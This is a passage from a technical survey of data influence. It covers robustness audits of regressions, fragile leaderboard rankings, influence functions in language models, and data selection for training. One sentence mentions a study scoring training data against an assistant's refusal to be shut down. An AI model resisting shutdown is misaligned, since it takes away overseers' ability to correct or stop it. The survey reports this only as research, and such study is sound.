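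Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that the largest change from removing k points goes to zero as n grows if k/n also goes to zero, as it does when k is fixed. Their result assumes that the examples are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution without heavy tails. If k instead stays proportional to n, the largest change does not go to zero, as in the example of the average.

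This result suggests that the microcredit trial is unusual. If profits were normally distributed, removing the 15 most influential of the 16,500 households would move the estimate by about 0.4 standard errors. In the trial, removing 15 households moved it by two standard errors, probably because profits were very uneven.

### Greedy search and certified bounds

A greedy search handles masking better than AMIP does. It calculates the exact effect of removing each remaining point, removes the one with the largest effect, refits the model and repeats. With two distant points at (10, 10), removing one makes the effect of the other huge, so the search removes that one next.

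Huang and colleagues compared the methods on data where removing at most 1% of the points could change a coefficient's sign. In one simulation, 1,000 points followed a downward trend, but a separate cluster of ten made the overall slope positive. AMIP and the sum of exact single effects both removed a mixture of ordinary and outlying points, which did not change the sign. The greedy search found all ten outliers. On a gene-expression dataset, the greedy search changed the sign by removing 172 of 65,539 points, while both simpler methods failed again. On 75,000 simulated points with 50 features, the greedy search took about 75 seconds and AMIP took 0.03 seconds.

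The greedy search can still fail, because it never restores a point it has removed. Hu and colleagues show that it fails whenever the most influential single point lies outside the most influential set. Adding a point at (1, 8) to the nine points at (1, 0) and the two at (10, 10) gives a slope of 0.990. If the limit is two removals, the search removes the new point first, because this lowers the slope by 0.034, while removing one point at (10, 10) lowers it by only 0.009. It then removes one of the points at (10, 10), which brings the slope to 0.917. Removing both points at (10, 10) would have lowered the slope to 0.8.

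Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which the exact greedy search missed a reversal that required removing at most 1% of the data. The search is less reliable for estimating how many points must be removed to reverse a conclusion. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) estimated this number up to three times more accurately than the greedy search in some regressions on Boston housing data.

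A successful search shows that removing a certain number of points is enough to reverse a result, but not that removing fewer would be too few. Freund and Hopkins (2023) stress in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* that an audit also needs a lower bound, a number below which no set of removals can reverse the result. Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithms provide one when there are few features, and certify that some of the housing results would hold if any half of the data were removed.

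In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) extended such certificates to economic datasets with hundreds of features. Their algorithms bound the first-order effect and the remaining correction separately, over all sets of a given size at once. The Nightlights dataset comes from a study of whether dictatorships report economic growth less accurately than democracies. A greedy search found 110 of its 3,895 observations whose removal reverses the main result, and the certificate shows that reversing it requires removing at least 29.

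In one regression from a study of cash transfers, with 4,543 observations, the search found five observations whose removal reverses the conclusion. The certificate shows that at least five are needed, so the minimum is exactly five. In another regression from the same study, with 10,368 observations, the search needed 555 removals, and the certificate shows that at least 178 are needed. Removing any 1% of the data therefore cannot reverse that result.

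Azar and colleagues examined which observations the audits remove from these two datasets. In the cash-transfer data, many of the removed observations had outcomes 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average, and some had outcomes more than 20 above. In Nightlights, the removed observations came from a few countries and years, so they were not independent. Fitting the cash-transfer data with the Huber loss, which limits the effect of large residuals, multiplied the number of removals needed for a reversal by roughly two to six. The estimates stayed close to the original ones, which supports the cash-transfer study's findings.

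A robust loss reduces a conclusion's dependence on a few data points but does not always remove it. Moitra and Rohatgi note that the points a conclusion depends on need not be outliers, and that removing an outlier that counts against a conclusion only strengthens it. Broderick and colleagues found that trimming extreme outcomes from the cash-transfer data did not necessarily make the results less sensitive.

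### Leaderboards that change with a few votes

Public rankings of language models are computed with a similar regression. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score θᵢ for each language model i, so that model i beats model j with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is a logistic regression with one data point per vote. Developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

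Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIP to these scores in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They searched for votes whose removal would reverse two models' order, then removed those votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change. On a historical Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Removing three votes changed which models made the top five.

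| Dataset | Judges | Removals that swap first and second place | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
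| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | None (match results) | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In Chatbot Arena, the second-ranked model moved into first place when two of its votes were removed. Both were surprising losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Improbable results like these get the most gradient weight, as in any logistic regression.

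The swap reflects how close the two scores were more than the quality of the votes. Huang and colleagues found that models with similar scores are the easiest to reorder. Such a small gap is weak evidence that one model is better, so it would be reasonable to treat the two GPT-4 versions as tied. Rankings that allow for ties can also change. On some leaderboards, a model that held first place alone, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty, no longer did once a small fraction of the votes was removed.

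MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is likely because its 80 questions were designed to separate models by ability and experts judged the answers. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so its scores may be further apart.

### Whether the worst set is worse than expected

There are about 10⁵¹ ways to choose 15 households out of 16,500. With so many possible sets, removing the most influential one will have a large effect even in ordinary data, so a large effect alone is weak evidence that something is wrong. A fair test compares it with the largest effect that chance would produce.

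Konrad and Kuschnig provide such a comparison for linear regression. They show that the influence of the most influential set can be described by two distributions from extreme-value theory, which studies the maximum of many random quantities. The probability of very large values falls exponentially in the first, the Gumbel distribution. It falls much more slowly, as a power of the value, in the second, the Fréchet distribution, so very large influence remains plausible there.

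The Fréchet distribution applies when the set has a fixed size and either the feature or the residuals have heavy tails, because one extreme point can then dominate. The Gumbel distribution applies when the tails are light. It also applies when the set grows with the sample but more slowly than it, because the effects of its many members average out. The test has three steps:

1. Choose the distribution from the size of the set and an estimate of how heavy the tails are.
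2. Put the suspected set aside and divide the remaining data into blocks. Find the largest influence in each block with a greedy search, and fit the distribution to these maxima. For the Gumbel distribution, adjust its location upward, because the maximum over a block tends to be smaller than the maximum over the full sample.
3. Calculate the probability p of a maximum at least as large as the observed one. A small p means that the influence is excessive.

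They applied the test to a disputed finding that rugged terrain goes with higher incomes in Africa, although it generally goes with lower ones. Removing the Seychelles and Rwanda changes the estimate by 0.070. Under the fitted Gumbel distribution, with location a = 0.028 and scale b = 0.006, the probability of a change at least this large is p = 1 − exp(−exp(−(0.070 − a)/b)), or about 0.001. The Seychelles alone also had excessive influence. This supports an earlier suspicion that the finding reflects the small size of some African countries rather than their terrain.

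The number of points removed and the size of the resulting change are not enough to determine whether those points are excessively influential. In a benchmark of 20,800 law-school records, removing 77 changed one racial group's coefficient from −0.041 to 0.112, a significant effect in the opposite direction. The test found this change within the expected range. Although the 77 records are a tiny part of the dataset, only 378 records are relevant to that coefficient. The test did find a smaller set of 17 records excessively influential (p = 0.019), even though removing them only moved the coefficient to −0.022.

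Passing the test therefore does not make a conclusion robust. The sign of the law-school coefficient still depends on those 77 records, even though chance could easily produce a set with as much influence. The method also assumes that features and residuals are independent, and its p-values are accurate only if it estimates the tails well, which is hard to do with a small sample.

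## Estimating which examples shaped a neural network

Neural networks have no exact deletion formula like the one for least squares, so finding an example's exact influence requires retraining without it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours of retraining to check its influence estimates. Researchers therefore usually estimate influence from the trained model alone, using the same first-order method that fails for high-leverage points in regression.

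### The influence-function formula

Let f(θ) be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability that a language model gives to a particular answer. The influence function of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

With n training examples, adding a copy of z changes f by about I(z)/n, and removing z changes it by about the same amount in the other direction. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

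- ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the example's gradient. Its negative is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters.
- H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how steeply the loss on all the data rises as the parameters move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push along steep directions and enlarges it along flat ones, where little else holds the parameters in place.
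- ∇f(θ) is the behaviour's gradient. It converts the resulting move in the parameters into a change in the behaviour.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The gradient is (−1, −1) for a training example's loss and (1, 1) for the behaviour, so each is equally sensitive to both parameters. The example's influence on the behaviour is 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, and 99% of it comes from the second, flatter direction. Without the curvature term, the two directions would contribute equally. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) points out that unusual examples can have gradients along nearly flat directions, so the formula can give outliers very high scores.

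### Approximating the formula in a large model

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) presents Anthropic's influence estimates for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The full Hessian, H, for the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. It might also have no usable inverse, because training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum, leaving some directions with zero or negative curvature. The researchers replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and never has negative curvature. The damping term λ adds a small positive curvature in every direction.

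G is as large as H, so they approximated it with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature):

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own curvature table.
2. In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, a token's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. Treat these two as statistically independent. An M × M table and a P × P table then determine the curvature of the whole layer.
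3. Find the eigenvectors, or principal directions, of both tables. Combining them in pairs gives MP directions for the layer.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions, and use it as the curvature there. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. Divide the behaviour's gradient along each direction by that curvature plus λ. Multiply the result by each training example's gradient to get the example's score.

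For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature table would have 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC uses 17 million entries for the two small tables and 4 million for the corrected curvatures.

Grosse and colleagues took other shortcuts. They included only the parameters of the feed-forward layers, which make up most of a language model, and left out the attention layers. They studied the pre-trained models, before fine-tuning. Calculating a gradient for every training sequence would have taken as much computation as pre-training, so they either scored only 10,000 sequences that shared words with the query, or scored an unfiltered sample of millions and used each gradient for many queries at once.

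Gradient similarity takes less compute because it leaves out the curvature. It multiplies the example's gradient by the behaviour's gradient, so an example scores high if a training step on it would also strengthen the behaviour. TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), lies between the two methods. It compresses the gradients, corrects them with a rough estimate of curvature and rescales them to the same length.

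In Grosse and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as a much slower iterative method and more accurate than gradient similarity. For their 810-million-parameter model, the sequences that gradient similarity ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the query.

### How influence is distributed

For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues scored more than 5 million training sequences against queries such as an assistant's refusal to be shut down. They fitted several distributions to the 500 highest scores. A power law fitted best for most queries, so the frequency of scores of size x falls roughly as x^(−α). The heaviest tails had α = 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. A power law with α below 3 has infinite variance, so a few very high scores can outweigh all the others in the sum of squares.

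In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1% is 50,000. If influence were spread equally within the top 1% and equally within the rest, the effective number of examples would be about 180,000 for the most concentrated query and 2.3 million for the least. These are upper limits, since they would fall, perhaps by a lot, if a few sequences held much of the top 1%'s influence.

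Each sequence contributed little in absolute terms. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole response by e, or about 2.7. None of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence that scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 corresponds to an increase in probability of about 11%. The responses were long, so their probabilities were far below 1/e, and even a sequence with a score of 1 would have explained only a small part of a response. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these responses from many sequences.

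They call the share of positive influence a crude measure because it ignores negative scores. If many small scores are random and cancel out, counting only the positive ones inflates the total and makes the top sequences' share look smaller than it is.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later used EK-FAC to measure influence in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million documents against 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Over the first 500 ranks, the scores again followed a power law, falling roughly as the rank to the power −0.35, so the 500th document had about a ninth of the influence of the first. The top 5% of documents accounted for about 20% of the positive influence.

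That last figure is weak evidence of concentration. If the scores were only normally distributed noise around zero, the top 5% would hold about 26% of the positive total, or 15% if the 5% is taken only from documents with positive scores. Noise would give the top 1% at most about 7%, so the 12% to 52% that Grosse and colleagues found is harder to explain as noise.

The share of influence held by the top documents doesn't show how much an answer depends on them, so the two need separate measurements. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents held a larger share of the influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, but their absolute influence was usually lower, so each document mattered less to the answer. The same documents also tended to influence many mathematical questions of one type. For two questions about the slope of a line that differed only in their numbers,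 the correlation between document scores was 0.89, compared with 0.08 for one pair of factual questions. The model seems to have learned a procedure from a broad set of documents, many of which demonstrate it in code or formulas.

Ruis and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect causal effects. They removed documents from a fine-tuning set in order of estimated influence and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the ranking for fine-tuning data, but they did not retrain on the pre-training data, where they measured the distribution of influence.

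### What the estimates predict

The dispute about reliability began when researchers compared estimates with the results of retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, made this comparison for the training examples with the highest estimated influence. For a small network trained on flower measurements, the rank correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 without one. The correlation also fell in wider or deeper networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15.

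The ImageNet result is partly due to a problem with the retraining. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model a little longer with every image included, its loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A shift of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million. They suggested testing groups of examples instead.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

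- Retraining starts from new random parameters, while the estimate describes a change from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones, and retraining has no such restriction.
- If training stopped early, retraining from the existing parameters also includes the effect of training for longer.

The errors from the first-order approximation and from inverting the curvature were at least ten times smaller in most of their networks. The estimates closely matched another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it, one looks for the parameters that minimize

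(average change in the model's predictions) + ε·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the trained parameters and ε is the extra weight on the example z, which is negative for a removal. This describes how the finished model would change if it had to fit z slightly better or worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same. Bae and colleagues argue that it is still useful for finding mislabelled or influential examples. However, it misses much of how a model depends on its training examples. An example might matter because it led the network to develop a certain feature early in training, and a calculation that stays close to the finished model cannot detect this.

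An example's score can also depend on timing. In *MATES* (2024), which selects pre-training data by estimated influence, a Wikipedia passage ranked first among 80,000 examples after 20,000 training steps and 22,998th after 30,000. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the order of two examples. One of the two scored high in the run where it came early and much lower in the other. Influence functions and two other common methods selected inconsistent sets of influential examples across random seeds.

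Panda and colleagues propose measuring an example's influence by how easily one could distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it, given the random variation between runs. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Their average effects are equal, but someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first, and someone who trains many models and keeps the best will care more about the second.

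*Distributional Training Data Attribution* includes this variation between training runs in its measure of influence. It treats each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and an example's influence is how much the distribution's average, variance or overall shape changes when the example is removed. In a small regression problem, removing the point with the most effect on the distribution barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A different point had the most effect on the average.

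On this view, comparisons with leave-one-out retraining fail mainly because deleting one example shifts the result much less than the variation between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* also gives a mathematical reason to trust influence functions that doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. Differentiating through every training step tracks an example's effect exactly. As training continues with shrinking steps and settles into a local minimum, this effect approaches the influence function, apart from a component along perfectly flat directions. In a regression network, the two had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

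This explains why a single retraining run is a poor test, but Bae and colleagues' objection still applies. The proof assumes that training converges, and language model training usually stops well before that. The experiments used small networks, so they don't show how well the estimates predict average effects in a model with billions of parameters.

### A controlled evaluation on language models

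Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on the language models they had trained with and without particular grammatical patterns and facts. The models came in two sizes, both based on the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers examined whether high-scoring sentences contain the relevant pattern or fact, what the other high-scoring sentences contain, and which approximation works best.

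They used only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the full model probably got them right because of the removed sentences. For each query, they scored about 5 million sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than an incorrect one. The table gives the highest share of the top ten sentences that contained the target, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens unless stated otherwise.

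| Target | Example | Share of top ten with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Questions with "which" and similar words | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | A country and its capital | up to 35% |
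| Facts, Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens) | A country and its capital | up to 26% |

Most of the other sentences in the top ten for grammar were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two items the fact connects, such as a city without its country, and 19% mentioned both.

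K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. BM25, a keyword search, found reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions, but did worse on the rest.

These results show that the scores help identify relevant sentences. They don't show that the scores predict the size of an effect, because Sindlinger and colleagues did not delete the top-ranked sentences and retrain. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* ran this test on smaller datasets. Sindlinger and colleagues report that it first set aside the sentences that directly showed a grammatical pattern, and that removing the most influential of the remaining sentences then lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size.

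### False concentration and hidden concentration

Errors in the scores can make influence look concentrated when it isn't. The most common cause is an example with an unusually large gradient. Suppose 1,000 examples support a behaviour equally well, but one has a gradient 100 times as long as the others. Gradient similarity gives that example 9% of the total score, which reduces the effective number of examples from 1,000 to 110, even if removing the example would change nothing.

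*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) reports that influence functions are generally susceptible to such outliers, and that a few tokens can dominate the gradient of a whole sequence. Grosse and colleagues found that sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant, so they normally left them out of their lists of top sequences. They could not tell whether these were errors or real effects. In Ruis and colleagues' results, the query with the steepest fall in influence was a request for the slope of a line, and its top-ranked document listed the times of a lunar eclipse in 1946. The sharpest apparent concentration in that model may therefore have been an error.

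Calculating scores at the end of training makes this worse, because mislabelled and difficult examples then have the largest gradients and dominate the scores. *TAKE* (2026) calls this the hard-sample bias. The other examples may still have been important, since their gradients may be small because the model learned from them.

The same effect can hide real concentration. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes a "low-loss penalty", in which examples that the model predicts confidently appear uninfluential, so whole groups of important examples can be missed. In the earlier example of 20 sentences that give a museum's founding date, each sentence has a gradient close to zero on the date's tokens once the model has memorized the date. All 20 could therefore receive low scores, even though deleting them all would remove the fact. The inverse curvature can partly offset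 this, because curvature also falls as the model becomes confident, but damping limits the correction.

A common remedy for both problems is to rescale every gradient to the same length. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) tried this on handwritten digits, some deliberately mislabelled. For an image of a 5, the top three examples after rescaling were correctly labelled 5s in a similar style. Without rescaling, a digit mislabelled as a 5 could rank highly because of its large gradient.

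Rescaling has its own drawbacks. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment on facts, 22% of the top ten examples were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to rescaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Rescaled scores also measure only how well two directions agree. They can still rank examples, but they no longer estimate how much the behaviour would change, so adding them up does not give shares of influence.

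Sampling can completely hide the concentration of influence in a few examples. If the museum's 20 sentences are in a corpus of a billion, a random sample of 5 million contains on average 0.1 of them, and about nine samples in ten contain none. In those samples, all the scores come from weakly related text, so influence looks widely spread. Preselecting sequences that share words with the query makes the sentences easier to find, but can miss more abstract connections. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the known relevant sentences to their sample, but this requires knowing in advance which sentences are relevant.

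*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single type of attribution may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a desired claim. Deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining several times can expose a false claim that a behaviour depends on a few examples, because the behaviour will survive the deletion. This test can still miss a real dependence on a few examples if the attribution method never ranked them highly.

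## What data pruning and example selection keep

Data pruning uses an estimate of each example's importance to decide whether to keep it. Most methods score every example, keep the top few percent and train a model on those. The scores usually come from a partly trained or smaller model, because measuring influence by deleting examples and retraining would take far more compute than pruning saves.

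### What the scores favour

Four kinds of score are common:

- The error norm is the length of the vector p − y. Here p holds the model's probabilities for the classes, and y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.
- The gradient norm is the length of the example's gradient.
- The forgetting count is the number of times during training that the model stops classifying the example correctly after having got it right.
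- Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the gradient of a few examples from a target task.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The error norm is 0.12 if the label is the first class and 1.31 if it is the second. A high error norm therefore means the example is difficult or its label is wrong. The gradient norm is high for mostly the same examples, since in a network's last layer it equals the error norm times the length of the layer's input. Forgetting counts are high for examples that the model learns unstably. An example that the model never gets right has a count of zero, so the method needs a separate rule for it.

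Selection by gradient similarity keeps the examples that most resemble the target, however easy or hard they are. LESS, a widely used version from 2024, first trains the model briefly on a random part of the data and saves it at several points. It then averages the similarity over those points, giving more weight to points with a higher learning rate.

The early pruning papers, on forgetting counts (2019) and the error norm (2021), were about image classifiers. In *Diversity Without Labels*, Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) retested both scores on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They also made a version of the dataset with ten copies of every image. The table gives test accuracy.

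| Selection | 5,000 images kept | 25,000 kept | 25,000 kept, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.9% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| Highest error norm | 26.3% | 94.9% | 31.3% |
| Highest forgetting count | 39.5% | 95.1% | 62.6% |
| Difficulty score with stratified sampling | 86.5% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| All images | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.3% |

Training on the hardest half of the dataset worked about as well as training on all of it, and slightly better than training on a random half. Training on the hardest tenth worked far worse than training on a random tenth, probably because the hardest tenth contained too few typical images to learn the classes from. Stratified sampling, which takes images from across the range of difficulty, worked best when a tenth of the data was kept, but worse than random selection when half was kept.

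### How top-ranked selection narrows a dataset

The last column shows how near-duplicates affect a ranking. If all ten copies of an image get similar scores, the top 25,000 contain only about 2,500 different images. A random sample of 25,000 contains about 20,000 different images, which explains why the duplicates hardly affected random selection.

Selecting examples by relevance alone can keep duplicates and drop other useful examples. Suppose five copies of one maths problem each have a relevance of 0.90 to the target task, and four other problems have relevances of 0.80, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60. Keeping the top five selects only the copies, and training on them is the same as training on one.

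Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, choose examples one at a time and subtract a penalty for similarity to those already chosen. The gain from adding x to a chosen set S is

gain(x) = relevance(x) − 2λ · Σ similarity(x, x′), summed over every x′ in S

Let the similarity be 1 between copies and 0 between different problems, and let 2λ be 0.2. The selection then goes as follows:

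1. A copy enters first, at 0.90. The other copies drop to 0.70.
2. B enters at 0.80.
3. C enters at 0.75.
4. A second copy enters at 0.70, ahead of D at 0.65. The remaining copies drop to 0.50.
5. D enters at 0.65.

The set now holds four different problems instead of one. With 2λ at 0.5, the remaining copies' scores would drop to 0.40 after the first pick, and the set would be one copy plus B, C, D and E. The form of the penalty matters too. *TraceICL* (2026), which selects examples to include in a prompt, counts only the similarity to the closest example already chosen. Under that rule, a penalty of 0.2 would never grow, and a third copy would beat D in the last step. A very large penalty, however, favours examples because they are unusual, even if they are irrelevant.

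Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a pool of 270,000 fine-tuning examples. They trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on selected subsets and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% of the data, LESS scored 50.2% and random selection scored 46.5%. With 0.5%, or 1,350 examples, LESS barely beat random selection, at 45.2% against 45.0%, while their method, which uses a penalty, reached 47.9%. Their method also adds as many as ten synthetic examples, but most of its gain came from the penalty.

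Selecting examples for a single target can yield only one kind of example, even without duplicates. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) mixed 5,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset with 5,000 general instructions, and selected 1,000 examples by gradient similarity to GSM8K. All 1,000 were maths problems, mostly with prompts of 30 to 66 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on them solved 26.3% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 38.9% after training on a random 1,000. Accuracy rose to 55.3% when Su and colleagues took half the examples from each source and spread them evenly over four ranges of prompt length, using the same scores to select examples within each group.

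General instructions helped surprisingly much on a maths test. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which required an exactly matching answer within 256 tokens, so a model could fail because of how it presented its answer. Retraining on an identical selection also moved accuracy by up to 8.9 points, and in one of the three selections the top-ranked set roughly tied with the random one. The benefit of the quotas is more certain, because they beat random selection all three times.

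Repeated rounds of selection can compound a preference for one kind of example. Suppose each round keeps half of the remaining maths problems but only a quarter of the remaining general instructions. Starting from 5,000 of each, three rounds leave 625 maths problems and 78 instructions, so the share of maths rises from 50% to 89%. If later rounds choose only from the survivors, a kind of example that disappears cannot return. Rescoring the whole pool with the updated model can counteract this when the score measures error, because examples the model has already fitted move down the ranking.

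### The hard-sample bias

Scores based on error or gradient length also have a hard-sample bias, in which mislabelled and noisy examples dominate the scores late in training.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples in two classes, ten of them mislabelled, and the inputs to the last layer all have the same length. Early in training, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every example, and the ten mislabelled examples account for 2.2% of the sum of the squared gradient norms. When that probability reaches 0.99, they account for 99%.

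*TAKE*, a method for replacing a large text dataset with a very small one, proves a version of this for self-influence, an example's estimated influence on its own loss. Suppose the clean examples have gradients no longer than ε and the noisy ones have gradients of at least δ. The noisy examples then have the higher average self-influence if

δ/ε > √(λ_max/λ_min)

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the noisy gradients must be more than ten times as long as the clean ones. The paper calls this condition mild, but the curvatures of a deep network can differ by a much larger factor. Plain gradient norms need no such condition.

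The remedy is to score examples over the whole of training. TAKE trains a simple classifier on fixed text features and records each example's gradient norm Iₙ,ₜ at 20 checkpoints. Example n gets the score

κₙ = Σₜ k(t) / Iₙ,ₜ

where the weight k(t) falls exponentially over time. Dividing by the gradient norm favours examples that the model fits well. The falling weight favours those it fits early, before it starts to memorize noise. A small language model then writes 5,000 candidate texts, and TAKE keeps those that best cover the original dataset, with each original example counted according to its score.

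For AG News, a set of 120,000 news items in four classes, the researchers kept 120 synthetic texts and trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify the news. Accuracy was 80.9% without the scores, 86.5% with them, and 78.3% with scores from the last checkpoint alone. On a task of recognizing duplicate questions, it was 63.7%, 66.3% and 62.2%, respectively.

This supports scoring over all of training but is only indirect evidence of the bias. The last-checkpoint version also divided by the gradient norm, so it would have favoured clean examples if the noisy ones still had large gradients. *TAKE* explains that version's failure by assuming that the classifier had by then memorized the noisy examples, leaving them with smaller gradients than the clean ones, but its proof of the bias assumes the opposite. The researchers did not count how many mislabelled examples each version favoured. Mindermann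 and colleagues' experiments with high-loss selection provide more direct evidence, since the examples it chose were overwhelmingly mislabelled. Favouring quickly fitted examples also gives little weight to the rare cases that Feldman showed to be worth memorizing.

### Selected sets against random ones

The best-known small fine-tuning set is LIMA, from 2023, which has 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred the resulting model to models trained on noisier datasets ten times as large. Because the datasets differed in both size and quality, this comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen examples were than a random 1,000 from the same source.

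Many automatic methods followed, typically choosing about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. Ivison and colleagues tested such methods on a pool of 5.8 million. When they selected 326,000 examples to serve seven tasks, random selection balanced across sources averaged 47.5%, and only two of the six automatic methods did better. The best, RDS+, averaged 50.9%, about the same as training on the entire pool, while selecting the examples with the highest loss averaged only 36.6%. RDS+ compares the model's internal representations of each candidate with those of examples from the target tasks. It selects examples for each of the seven tasks in turn, which limits the influence of any one task.

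These comparisons hold the amount of training data equal, but scoring the pool also takes compute. Ivison and colleagues estimate that running a model on a token takes a third as much compute as training on it once, and they trained for two passes. If all examples were equally long, scoring 5.8 million would therefore take as much compute as fine-tuning on about 970,000, which is 97 times as much as fine-tuning on a selection of 10,000. Counting this compute, RDS+ became clearly better than random selection only when they selected roughly 326,000 examples or more.

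Results since then have mostly favoured selection, whether the comparison was with other selections of the same size or with the full pool:

- *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) improved on a random choice of 8,192 examples, but only slightly when the pool and the target came from the same dataset.
- In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), 10,000 selected examples beat rival selections of the same size. On a noisy pool of worked reasoning, they beat the full pool by 4.9 points with one model and 3.3 with another.
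- *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% did better than models trained on everything in nearly every evaluation.

Selection therefore seems to help most when the pool is noisy or unlike the target. A random sample is hard to beat when the pool is clean and resembles the target.

### Easy or hard examples

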